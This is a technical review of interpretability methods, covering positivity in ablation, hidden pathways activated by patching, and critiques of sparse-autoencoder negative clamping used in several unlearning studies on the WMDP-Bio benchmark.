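In an ablation study, a researcher could tilt the distribution of the feature itself. The earlier virus feature is 8 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Tilting with $\delta = -0.1$ would reduce the share of 8s to about 4.8%, and stronger tilting could make them arbitrarily rare, but no amount of tilting could produce −20. However, tilting answers a different question, because the result describes a model in which the feature fires less often rather than one in which it is absent.

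Resample ablation has the same advantage, because it draws only values that the component takes on some input. But a value that is common in general may be impossible in a particular context, as with the draws made without regard to a person's stress.

### What positivity is for in a network

A researcher can write any value into a network and read off the output, even when positivity is violated. An epidemiologist would have to estimate the missing outcome with a statistical model, but here the researcher can run the network and observe it. The output at −20 is therefore an exact fact about the edited network. A claim of suppression is about that edited network, so it does not depend on positivity.

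A claim about what a model uses is a claim about the unedited network. Training adjusted the later layers on states that training texts produced, so their responses to other states are largely accidental. For example, closing the earlier gate at −15 showed nothing about how the model ordinarily produced its answers. Positivity prevents this mistake by restricting the comparison to states in which the model ordinarily operates.

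The positivity condition is impossible to meet if applied literally. A network without randomness gives a component only one value on a given input, so every other value has probability zero. The researcher has to choose a broader category of inputs, such as all questions about viruses, and ask whether the replacement value occurs on some of them alongside similar activations elsewhere in the network. The breadth of that category is a matter of judgement, so two researchers who choose differently can disagree about whether the same edit satisfies positivity.

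The distinction between structural and chance violations also applies to networks, and is easier to apply there. If a feature never takes the value 6 on a thousand prompts, the researcher can run a million more. Sometimes the researcher can tell from the network's formula alone whether the feature can take that value.

### Zeros, means and negative values

An attention head's output is a long list of numbers, so it would be exactly zero only by coincidence. In practice, it matters more whether the output ever comes close to zero. If a head's outputs cluster tightly around an average far from zero, zero ablation creates an unfamiliar state on every token, as may have happened with head 3 in Gemma. Models trained with dropout are an exception to this.

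Zero ablation can put a model in a state it never produces, even when the ablated SAE feature is usually 0. The virus feature, for example, is 0 only on tokens that do not concern viruses. If a researcher zeroes it on a virology question, the feature is inactive while every other sign of the topic remains. With real features this combination may occur naturally, because a more specialised feature sometimes takes the general one's place. The researcher can check by searching for virology texts on which the feature is 0.

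Mean ablation's replacement value of 0.8 is less abnormal than −20 because it lies between two values the later layers normally receive. Whether those layers work properly on values in between depends on the model.

Negative feature values are a structural violation of positivity because the encoder's ReLU rules them out for every text, so excluding some inputs cannot help. However, the encoder is part of the SAE, and the language model receives only the shifted residual stream. If the researcher ran the encoder again on this stream, it would usually output 0 for the feature. The negative value is therefore impossible under the encoder's formula, but researchers must measure the resulting stream to learn how unusual it is.

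### A model designed so that zero has a fixed meaning

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these difficulties by building a model around its reference value. They attach a layer of human-readable concepts to an existing network. In an aircraft controller, the concepts are lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive. Each concept is a vector, and training pushes its length towards 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. An attention head then combines the vectors to produce the output. Its projections have no bias terms, so a zero vector adds nothing to the sum, and setting every concept to zero always gives the same output.

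This all-zero state still violates positivity, since exactly two of the four concepts are active in every sample. Rountree and colleagues justify using the state by the architecture and do not claim that it occurs in the data. A fixed meaning can replace positivity if the designer builds it in. The heads and features of an ordinary language model have no such guaranteed meaning.

Even in their model, zeroing a concept differs from deleting it. The attention head gives each concept a share of attention proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is the concept's score. A zero vector has a score of 0, and $e^0 = 1$, so it still receives some attention. Suppose two concepts have scores of 2 and 1. The second receives 27% of the attention. Zeroing the first raises the second's share to 73%, whereas deleting the first would raise it to 100%.

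For their main measurements, Rountree and colleagues exchange concept vectors between similar test inputs instead of replacing them with zero. An aircraft cannot be in lead and lag pursuit at once, so they exchange those two vectors together, which ensures that every combination of labels occurs in the data. By this measure, the concepts labelled as present accounted for 94.5% of the effect on the aircraft's controls, compared with 50.0% in an earlier concept model.

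### How natural values combine into an unnatural state

Most patching experiments omit this precaution. They insert a value from one input while the remaining activations come from another. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a simple geometric argument to show why this tends to create states outside the region that the model naturally produces.

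Suppose two activations always lie within a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. One input produces $(r, 0)$ and another produces $(0, r)$, both on the edge of the disc. If a researcher takes the first activation from one input and the second from the other, the result is $(r, r)$. Its distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41\,r$$

so it lies outside the disc, although each of its two values occurs naturally.

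The argument extends to any number of activations. If every mixture stays inside the natural region, replacing one activation at a time can produce any combination of naturally occurring values, so the region must contain all such combinations. Among convex regions (those without holes or dents), only boxes with sides parallel to the axes do, because the range of each activation in a box does not depend on the others. Activations in real networks are usually correlated, so some mixtures will fall outside the natural region, although any particular patch may stay within it.

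A second example shows how such a mixture can mislead. The output of a small layer is

$$y = h_1 - h_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}h_4$$

On every natural input, $h_1$ equals $h_2$, so the two cancel and the output depends only on the other two activations. One input produces the activations $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and an output of 1, and another produces $(3, 3, -1, -1)$ and an output of −1. Copying only $h_2$ from the second input into the first gives $(1, 3, 1, 1)$ and changes the output to −1, which makes it look as if $h_2$ determined the decision. Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practice, but approximate cancellation would cause the same kind of error.

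They also measured how far three common methods move activations in Llama language models. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two classes of input to an activation. SAE reconstruction replaces an activation with the SAE's approximation of it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find directions that, when swapped between inputs, produce the expected answer. For all three, the edited activations differed more from natural activations than two sets of natural activations differed from each other.

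Grant and colleagues did not test zero ablation or negative clamping, and they stress that divergence alone does not invalidate a method. Still, the SAE result is another reason to add only the change in a feature rather than substitute the whole edited reconstruction, which takes the model out of its natural states whatever the replacement value.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural state is harmless if the later computation does not depend on what makes it unnatural. If a layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$, adding any $v$ with $Wv = 0$ leaves the result the same, because $W(h + v) = Wh$. Grant and colleagues give another example, in which the later layers respond only to the sign of an activation. Changing its value from 2 to 5 then has no effect on the output, even if 5 never occurs alongside the other activations.

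Divergence is pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. Grant and colleagues build a circuit with three ReLU units whose outputs sum to a score. A score above 0 means class A, and a score of 0 means class B. Each class has two natural inputs. To turn B into A, they add the average difference between the classes to each B input. The last row of the table applies their weights to the average of the two A inputs.

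| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B input plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two A inputs | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The intervention turns both B inputs into A, but it succeeds on the first only by activating unit 3, which never fires on a natural input. A researcher who looked only at the score would conclude that the added difference works through the circuit's ordinary mechanism for recognising A.

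The average of the two A inputs activates no hidden pathway and scores 0, so the circuit classifies it as B. Mean ablation can therefore remove a behaviour even when every input used to compute the mean shows that behaviour, because each input may rely on a different unit.

An intervention can change a model's behaviour in ways that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the circuit with a third class and an activation that represents context. Ordinarily, a context activation below 1 cannot trigger the third class. After the intervention on the first B input, any value above 0.75 triggers it. If the experiment tests only contexts below 0.75, the intervention appears to work as intended. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and no practical experiment can test every context for it.

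Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on the claim. A hidden pathway undermines the claim that the model ordinarily uses a feature, but not the claim that a given edit controls the output, since the pathway is part of how the edit works. A dormant change could undermine the claim about the edit too, because the edit might fail in contexts outside the test.

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce the risk by adding a term to the DAS training objective that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. In a Llama model, small weights on this term reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. They caution that hidden pathways may remain even when the divergence is smaller.

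### Hidden pathways planted in four models

To find out whether distance from natural activations reveals a hidden pathway, a researcher needs cases in which the pathway is known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases by planting pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit computes

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(u \cdot z - b)$$

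where $z$ is the input to a later MLP layer and $u$ is a chosen direction. They set $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot z$ on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but it can fire if an intervention pushes the activations beyond their usual range.

The planted pathways took four forms. The first added new units that wrote directly towards an answer. The second drove one existing neuron and the third drove 64, in both cases possibly beyond their usual values. The fourth drove 128 neurons but kept each within its natural range, so only the combination was unnatural.

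Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions, some of them on unmodified models. The tests with planted pathways used two tasks. In one, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". An intervention counted as successful if it made the model give the answer to a different prompt. Liu and Chen then switched off the planted pathways. If the model then returned to its original answer, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

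They compared several measures by AUROC, the probability that a measure gives a higher score to a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than to a genuine one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Two of the measures were distances at the point of intervention, one to the nearest natural activation and the other to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations (local PCA). On the gender task, both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model. Neither exceeded 0.62 on either task.

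Scores below 0.5 mean that the wrong-mechanism successes usually lay closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while the model's own mechanism often requires a larger one. Distance did somewhat better when they included unsuccessful interventions and used it to identify those that drew most of their decision margin from a planted pathway, with local PCA scoring between 0.53 and 0.84. A large distance is therefore a reason for caution, but an intervention that appears to work can still rely on the wrong mechanism even when it stays close to natural activations.

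Their alternative is to record the range of each MLP neuron's activations in later layers on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while holding each neuron within its range, and measure how much of the model's preference for the answer disappears. If most of it disappears, the preference depended on abnormal activity in those neurons.

This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 for the three kinds of pathway that can push neurons out of range. The new units score high almost automatically, because their natural range is exactly 0 and the test switches them off. The test was much worse at finding pathways that stayed in range, scoring between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also moves each layer's activations towards natural combinations reached 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen, but only 0.48 on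 gender in Qwen.

Optimised interventions were especially likely to use the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on the gender task in models with the first three kinds of pathway, 81 to 100% of its successes relied mainly on them. In GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share from nearly all to under 5%. Optimal ablation, which also searches by gradient descent, could arrive at a constant that activates an otherwise unused pathway.

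### How common the problem is

Planted pathways cannot show how often such pathways exist in ordinary models. According to Liu and Chen, Makelov and colleagues had already constructed a case in which patching succeeded through a dormant pathway, and Wu and colleagues had disputed how often that happens in practice.

Liu and Chen's results for unmodified models give some support to the view that successful interventions rarely depend on out-of-range activity. They counted the successful interventions in which such activity contributed more than a typical natural margin. For ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, the share was at most 0.8% for every model and task, including indirect object identification, which they used only with unmodified models. Some of these interventions multiplied mean differences by up to five, so the low rates are not due only to small edits.

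They also tried a restricted form of DAS that cannot use the directions in which natural activations vary most, or the direction that ordinary DAS finds. If the genuine signal lies in those directions, any success must come from elsewhere. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one main direction excluded, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes depended on out-of-range activity, probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions.

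In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, about 30% of successes on verb agreement depended on out-of-range activity (49 of 154 when one main direction was excluded, and 47 of 155 when four were). On gender, the share was 12 to 14%. All these cases came from interventions on the last token at layer 20, and full patches at the same place produced none. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they cannot confirm the mechanism without a planted pathway. Later layers may also react to the test itself, which could exaggerate the dependence.

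The opposing view, that hidden pathways are common but hard to detect, could still be right because the test misses most pathways that stay in range. In models with planted pathways, it detected 80 to 94% of the wrong-mechanism successes involving the first three kinds, but at most 2.6% of those involving in-range pathways. Even if 30% of all successes in an unmodified model relied on in-range pathways, the test would flag no more than about 0.8% of all successes on that basis. The low rates are therefore good evidence against widespread reliance on abnormal single neurons in these tasks, but almost no evidence about abnormal combinations. The test also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that runs through attention.

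Liu and Chen's low rates apply only to interventions that produce another prompt's answer. An ablation meant to remove a capability usually makes the model stop giving the right answer, without necessarily making it give any particular other one. This is easier than producing a specified answer, because many kinds of disruption can make a model fail. The low rates are therefore no reassurance to a researcher who has zeroed a head or clamped a feature to −20 and seen the score fall.

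## Experiments that clamp features to negative values to make a model forget

Researchers have used negative clamping mainly to make models forget dangerous knowledge. Later work followed the approach of Farrell and colleagues, who in 2024 clamped biology-related SAE features to a fixed negative value wherever they were active.

Farrell and colleagues tested the method on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Its biology section, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each. Google's small model gemma-2b-it answered 560 of them correctly (44%), but guessing would give about 25%. To filter out lucky guesses, they asked each question with its options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the 172 questions that the model answered correctly every time.

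Even this filter does not guarantee that the questions test knowledge of biology. On 39 of the 172 questions, the model still chose the right option in all 24 orders when it was shown only the options. In this benchmark, the longest option is right 42% of the time, and options such as "All of the above" are usually right. A lower score on those 39 questions, nearly a quarter of the test, could mean that an edit disrupted the model's use of cues in the options.

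### One feature and one question

Feature 9163, from an SAE on the ninth of the model's 18 layers, responds to text about evolution, mutation and adaptation. Its highest recorded value was 10.88. Farrell and colleagues picked a question about natural selection in bacteria, whose correct answer was A, and clamped the feature to values from 0 down to −200.

| Value written | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|
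| 0 | None noticeable; A stays above 0.99 |
| −5 | Very little |
| −10 to −15 | A begins to fall and C rises in proportion |
| −18 to −20 | C passes 0.99 |
| Below −20 | Probabilities stay roughly constant |

The probability of A can stay close to 1 even as the model's preference for A weakens. If the model's score for A exceeded its score for C by 10, halving that lead would lower the probability of A only from 0.99995 to 0.993. But Farrell and colleagues also examined the scores, and the score for A likewise began to fall only at clamp values between −10 and −15.

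On this question, therefore, the model gave the same answer whether the feature had its ordinary value or 0, and the answer changed only at values the feature never takes. The gate in the earlier example with $x$ and $m$ behaved the same way. Farrell and colleagues conclude that zero ablation is ineffective and that negative values are necessary. That is a fair conclusion about how to change the model's answer. However, the failed zero ablation is better evidence about what the model uses. It is evidence that the model doesn't use this feature to answer the question, unless other features were carrying the same information.

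### Wrong answers and guessing

If the clamp had deleted the relevant knowledge and the model had responded sensibly, the model would have given each option a probability of about 0.25. Instead, it became almost certain of C. An even guess has a log loss of about 1.39 on the right answer, while the clamped model's loss was more than 4.6. Missing information alone does not explain the difference, which looks more like spoofing.

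Farrell and colleagues then reordered the options. The clamp made the model fail in 19 of the 24 orders and left it correct in 5. With other features and questions, the number of failures ranged from 2 to 24. They suggest that a perfectly unlearned model should be correct in at most 6 orders. They say an intervention could achieve this by destroying the knowledge, so that the model guesses, or by replacing it with new information, so that the model gives the same wrong answer each time. They leave open which is easier or more desirable.

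The number of correct orders is a poor way to tell these apart, because very different strategies produce similar counts:

| Strategy | Correct orders out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Choose the right option | 24 |
| Guess afresh each time | 6 on average |
| Always choose the same letter | Exactly 6 |
| Always choose the same wrong option | 0 |
| Recognise the right option and avoid it | 0 |

The last strategy easily stays within the limit of 6, but it requires the model to know the right answer. A model that guessed at random each time would exceed the limit on about 39% of questions. The observed count of 5 rules out a model that always avoided the right option or always chose the same letter, but a model that answered C in nearly every order would get a count close to 5. To narrow this down, a researcher would have to record which option the model chose in each order as well as whether it was right.

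Unlearning could realistically make a model favor one answer letter. Farrell and colleagues compared their method with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes a model's weights to move its activations on hazardous texts in a different direction. After RMU, gemma-2b-it answered A on 62% of questions, up from 25%.

An average over many questions is more informative than a count on one question. If the right answers are spread evenly over the letters, a model with no relevant information should score about 25%, whether it guesses, repeats a letter or follows an irrelevant property of the options. A score far below 25% would mean the output still depends on the right answer, as the gate's output did at −30.

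### Where the clamp acts

On the question about bacteria, feature 9163 was active mainly on the text of option A, so the clamp applied its negative value mainly there. The model may have rejected A because the edit made the activations on that text abnormal, even though its knowledge of biology was intact, an explanation Farrell and colleagues do not discuss. When the options are reordered, the clamp still acts mainly on the same text, so this explanation also predicts failure in most orders.

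Because the clamp is not a total ablation, anyone who could read the feature's value at each token could still have identified the right answer, option A, from the edited activations.

A researcher could test this explanation by applying the −20 clamp to the text of a wrong option instead. If the model then avoided that option, the clamp's position would account for much of the effect. A second test could apply the clamp to every token of the prompt, so that it no longer singled out any option. If the model went back to answering A, the original result would have depended on where the clamp was applied.

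### Random features as controls

In a clamp, the SAE's encoder determines where the edit acts, and its decoder determines the direction in which the edit pushes the activations. Farrell and colleagues recognised that the encoder might simply be detecting biology questions, in which case a large push in any direction would disrupt the answer.

A control experiment still used the biology features as detectors but clamped randomly chosen features instead. In gemma-2b-it, clamping the random features caused as much forgetting as clamping the biology features. In gemma-2-2b-it, a later model, it caused much less forgetting and did more damage to performance on ordinary web text.

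The two experiments differed in more than the model. In gemma-2-2b-it, Farrell and colleagues clamped layer 3 and chose the features that were most often active in a biology corpus, excluding those common in ordinary text. In gemma-2b-it, they clamped layer 9 and chose features by testing whether a clamp of −20 changed the model's answers to the benchmark questions. The second procedure favours features that are active where clamping can change an answer, which may be why the direction mattered less. The fall in accuracy in gemma-2b-it is therefore not evidence that the biology directions held the knowledge. In gemma-2-2b-it, the direction did matter, so indiscriminate disruption can't be the whole explanation. But a direction can matter without holding the knowledge, if it interferes with an answer that the model computes elsewhere.

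A larger experiment showed that editing random features can remove an answer very effectively. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tried to make Gemma-2-2B replace one answer with another, such as one state capital with another. Their features came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates the computations of the MLP layers. They suppressed features labelled as related to the original answer and amplified features related to the new one. For comparison, they applied the same edits to an equal number of random features in each layer.

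| Topic | Original answer disappeared: labelled features | Original answer disappeared: random features | New answer appeared: labelled features | New answer appeared: random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors of books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Company founders | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

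The random sets eliminated the original answer in 74 to 88% of cases, and did so more often than the labelled sets in three of the four topics, but they almost never produced the new answer. Birardi and Paulo conclude that an edit only needs to cover enough of the circuit to suppress an answer, but must include the right features to produce a particular one.

These results do not isolate the effect of negative values, because Birardi and Paulo multiplied the suppressed features' contributions by −2 and amplified other features by a factor of 20 in the same runs. The amplification may have caused much of the suppression. They describe the multiplier of −2 as driving a contribution to near zero, but adding −2 times a contribution to the stream reverses it. Even so, the experiment shows that the disappearance of a correct answer is weak evidence of which features were edited.

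Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on Gemma-3-4B in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how language models represent the characters they play. They pushed the activations along 50 random directions in each of three layers, using distances typical of real features. A direction passed their test if an AI judge found the same behavioural change in at least 10 of 12 outputs under at least two of six conditions. In the three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% of the random directions passed.

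Between 69 and 85% of the random directions that passed had no clear effect that held across most conditions, compared with 21 to 26% of the real features. Some real features made a role-played character talk like the default assistant, which no random direction did. Danilov and colleagues could make this comparison because they had many kinds of behaviour to examine. In a multiple-choice test of forgetting, the only effect recorded is often a wrong answer, which random edits can easily cause.

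The design of the control also matters. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws 64 control features uniformly from the 65,536 in each layer. These match the edited features in number but not in how often or how strongly they are active. Farrell and colleagues' control keeps the original detector, so it also matches the places where the edit acts.

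### Side effects

Farrell and colleagues measured unwanted damage by testing the model on history, geography, computer science and ageing questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, and by checking how much worse it predicted ordinary web text. On gemma-2-2b-it they clamped 10, 20 or 50 features at once. At similar levels of forgetting, clamping reduced MMLU accuracy more than RMU did but harmed web-text prediction less. Farrell and colleagues judged the side effects to be similar to RMU's or larger, and wrote that either SAE training or the intervention would have to change greatly for the method to succeed.

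A stable MMLU score shows that the edit has not destroyed the model's general ability to answer multiple-choice questions. But biology features are rarely active on history questions, so the clamp seldom acts there. Few side effects on history therefore mainly show that the features activate selectively, and there would be just as few if the clamp wrote something completely arbitrary on biology questions. Harmless biology questions that activate the same features would be a stricter test of what the clamp does when it acts.

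### Conditional clamps

Later researchers reduced side effects by making the clamp act less often. Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, tested two versions on gemma-2-2b. "Clamp Prime" sets a biology feature to a negative value only when that feature exceeds a small threshold. When a biology feature exceeds the threshold, "Refusal Clamp" instead sets a different feature to a negative value, one that an automatic labelling system had associated with refusing requests.

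| Method | Value written | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 58.60% | 57.10% |
| RMU | None (changes the weights) | 31.50% | 58.34% |
| Clamp Prime | −300 on five biology features | 29.85% | 55.17% |
| Refusal Clamp | −500 on one refusal feature | 27.18% | 53.52% |

Refusal Clamp produced the lowest WMDP-Bio score, although it did not edit any biology feature. The model probably had not learned to refuse, because a negative value should, if anything, push it away from refusal. In a small attack test on one question, the model with Refusal Clamp produced gibberish, as did the RMU model. The simplest explanation is that a value of −500 disrupts the model whenever the detector responds. Khoriaty and colleagues could have checked this directly by clamping a random feature instead of the refusal feature, but they did not run that test.

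Their scoring method also cannot distinguish forgetting from some other failures. They first convert accuracy into the share of above-chance performance that the edited model retains:

$$R = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\max(\epsilon,\ \text{accuracy after} - 0.25)}{\max(\epsilon,\ \text{accuracy before} - 0.25)}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a very small positive number. The final score is $R$ on MMLU multiplied by $1 - R$ on WMDP-Bio. An accuracy of 25% on WMDP-Bio counts as almost perfect forgetting, and so does an accuracy of 0%, although a model that scored 0% would have to be avoiding the right answers systematically.

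Khoriaty and colleagues claim that their method performs comparably to RMU and is relevant to unlearning. They acknowledge that it would protect only models whose weights are secret, because anyone with the weights could remove the clamp. The results support the claim that clamping suppresses the capability on this test.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, use the whole prompt to decide whether to clamp. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, measures the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active. If the share is higher than in about 95% of ordinary texts, the method sets every selected feature to a large negative constant at every token; otherwise, it changes nothing.

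They evaluated the method on gemma-2-2b-it with the 522 WMDP-Bio questions that the model had answered correctly in every order of the answer options. Accuracy fell from 100% to 29.64%, compared with 50.00% for RMU and 59.22% for Farrell and colleagues' method. Their method's accuracy on MMLU questions selected in the same way was 99.34%. These are best-case figures for each method, taken from the settings that reduced WMDP-Bio accuracy most while keeping at least 99% of MMLU accuracy.

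The original clamp wrote the negative value only at tokens where the feature was active, so the value could distinguish one answer option from the others. Writing the constant at every token of a flagged prompt prevents this. Comparing two flagged prompts gives the controlled direct effect at that constant. The low score therefore shows that a negative clamp can suppress answers without acting selectively on the text of the right option. This result does not establish what happened with feature 9163, which was in a different model.

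Muhamed and colleagues write the edit as $\mathrm{do}(f = -c)$, the standard notation for an intervention that fixes a variable, and describe it as severing a causal pathway from the prompt. But fixing the features at 0 on flagged prompts would sever the same pathway. If cutting off the features' information were enough to cause the forgetting, clamping them to 0 should cause it too. They report clamps between −10 and −500, so their results don't allow a comparison with 0.

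Their argument for choosing features has a related gap. They prove that a feature's average squared activation is proportional to the effect of setting the feature to 0, assuming the effect is linear between 0 and the observed value, but they use this result to choose features that they then clamp far below 0. In Farrell and colleagues' example, the answer hardly changed between 0 and −5 and then switched completely by −20, so a feature's effect at 0 may be a poor guide to its effect at a large negative value.

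The method worked about equally well with any clamp between −100 and −500. Muhamed and colleagues present this as a practical advantage because users don't have to tune the value carefully. This result also resembles the plateau below −20 for feature 9163. Once the edit has overwhelmed the model's ordinary processing, a more negative clamp may change the score little.

On a second benchmark, the result depended heavily on the test. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the model on either news articles or Harry Potter books, then clamped features to −500 to make each copy forget its texts. The model's score on questions about the texts fell by 98.5% for the news and 94.7% for the books, but its score for reproducing passages word for word fell by only about 44% in both cases. Anyone claiming that the clamp suppresses knowledge of a text therefore has to specify the kind of prompt. Muhamed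 and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee complete removal.

### The negative clamp as a benchmark

*SAEBench* (2025) uses negative clamping to compare SAEs. For its unlearning test, it selects and clamps features as Farrell and colleagues did in gemma-2-2b-it, and repeats this with different selection thresholds, numbers of features and negative values. An SAE's score is the lowest WMDP-Bio accuracy among the settings that keep MMLU accuracy above 0.99.

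This rule favors whichever setting does the most damage on WMDP-Bio without affecting MMLU. It can show which SAE works best for selective suppression, but not which one best represents the knowledge a model uses, because a feature could score highly just by detecting when to apply a disruptive edit. A random-decoder control for each SAE would help distinguish these cases.

*AbsTopK* (2025) applies the same test to an unusual SAE design whose features can be positive or negative, and reports 1 minus the original accuracy so that higher scores mean more forgetting. Features in an ordinary SAE can't be negative, but this design's encoder can produce moderately negative values, which may represent an opposing concept. The same clamp could therefore insert a value that one SAE's encoder can never produce and that another's can produce but is wrong for the input, so a difference between their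 scores need not reflect a difference in quality.

### Scaling features for a narrow target

A request to forget may concern one person rather than a broad topic like biology. Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026), in *Neuralyzing the Trace*, studied this case with TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictitious authors. They argue that ordinary SAE training favours patterns that account for much of the variation in the activations, and that information about one author accounts for very little. Their method, SCALPEL, adds a training objective that brings different descriptions of the same author together and separates them from other text.

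The full version of SCALPEL produced features that were far more specific to individual authors than those of an ordinary SAE. For each author, Zehavi and colleagues divided a feature's average activity on that author by its activity on background text. For the five most selective features, this ratio averaged about 1.9 in the ordinary SAE and 24.5 in SCALPEL.

They measured forgetting by a margin, the average probability of the correct answers the model should keep minus that of the correct answers it should forget. During tuning, SCALPEL reached margins of 0.517 to 0.533 across three models, close to RMU's 0.524 to 0.531, while the ordinary SAE reached 0.073, 0.088 and 0.313. Better features thus made suppression much more selective, even though the type of intervention was the same.

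SCALPEL subtracts a multiple $\alpha$ of each selected feature's contribution. In terms of the feature's value $f$, the edit is

$$f \;\rightarrow\; (1 - \alpha) f$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ is zero ablation. With $\alpha = 2$, a value of 8 becomes −8, and with $\alpha = 8$ it becomes −56. For any $\alpha$ other than 1, different values of the feature stay different after the edit, so the feature's information is rescaled but not lost. When $\alpha$ is above 2, the edit makes the differences between values larger.

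Zehavi and colleagues began each search with strengths of 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, then refined the best one. Every nonzero strength on that list reverses the feature's sign, but the refinement can reach values near 1, so the margins do not show that reversal was necessary. A separate result at exactly 1 would show how much forgetting comes from removing the features' contribution. Farrell and colleagues had also tried multiplying features by a negative number, and found that a fixed clamp achieved similar forgetting with fewer side effects.

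Zehavi and colleagues appropriately limit their claim in *Neuralyzing the Trace*. They describe the result as unlearning "under intervention, not certified deletion" and state that the information remains in the parameters.

### Detection without a replacement value

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) use no replacement value in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*. They train a small classifier on SAE features to recognise when a model is processing the topic it should forget. When the classifier detects that topic, the system answers "I don't know." Otherwise the original model runs unchanged. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, accuracy fell well below that of the methods that change weights, while MMLU accuracy stayed within 1% of the original.

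Li and colleagues prove that if the classifier misses a fraction $\epsilon$ of the relevant cases and the fixed reply reveals nothing, average leakage is at most $\epsilon$ times the worst possible leakage. The guarantee depends entirely on detection, and they describe their approach as access control over a frozen model.

Conditional clamps also depend on a detector, but their effect after detection is harder to predict. A user can recognise "I don't know" as a refusal, but the clamp on feature 9163 produced a wrong answer with more than 99% confidence, which a user could mistake for knowledge. Li and colleagues' results also show that selective suppression on a benchmark is possible without editing any feature, so suppression alone does not establish that the edited features contained the knowledge.

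### The case for steering in both directions

Danilov and colleagues carefully defend pushing features beyond zero. They tested each feature by adding its direction to the model's activations at every token and, in separate runs, subtracting it, both times at twice the feature's peak value. They considered ablation and rejected it for two reasons. An SAE may split one representation across several features, so removing one leaves the others intact. The model may also hold the same information at several tokens and recover it from another position. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed the behaviour they knew it was associated with.

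A negative value could overcome such redundancy. Suppose two features share a direction and each has a value of 8 on questions about viruses. Later layers then receive a total of 16 along that direction, compared with 0 on other topics.

| Value written to the first feature | Second feature | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (no edit) | 8 | 16 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| −8 | 8 | 0 |
| −20 | 8 | −12 |

Zeroing the first feature leaves half the signal, which may be enough for the model to answer normally. Setting it to −8 cancels the second feature, so the total is the same as if both features were 0, which is its ordinary value for other topics. A negative value is a reasonable way to remove a shared signal here, even though the SAE's encoder can never produce one. Setting the first feature to −20, however, brings the total far below anything the later layers normally receive.

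This defence justifies some negative values, but how negative they should be depends on how much of the signal the other features carry. A researcher can check this by measuring the edited activations along the feature's direction and comparing them with activations on unrelated text. The answer did not switch completely until feature 9163 was clamped to about −18 to −20, although its own activation never exceeded 10.88. If cancellation is the explanation, other features must have supplied nearly twice as much of the signal as feature 9163 ever did. That is possible, but the experiment provides no direct evidence for it.

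Danilov and colleagues acknowledge that their steering takes the model outside its ordinary states and that they chose its strength by convention. In a separate experiment, they used pushes of only a quarter or half of the typical peak value. They measured how far each push moved the model between its default character and a role-played one, then subtracted the movement expected from random features with a similar direction. A small push with a matched control is better evidence about a particular feature than a large push without one.

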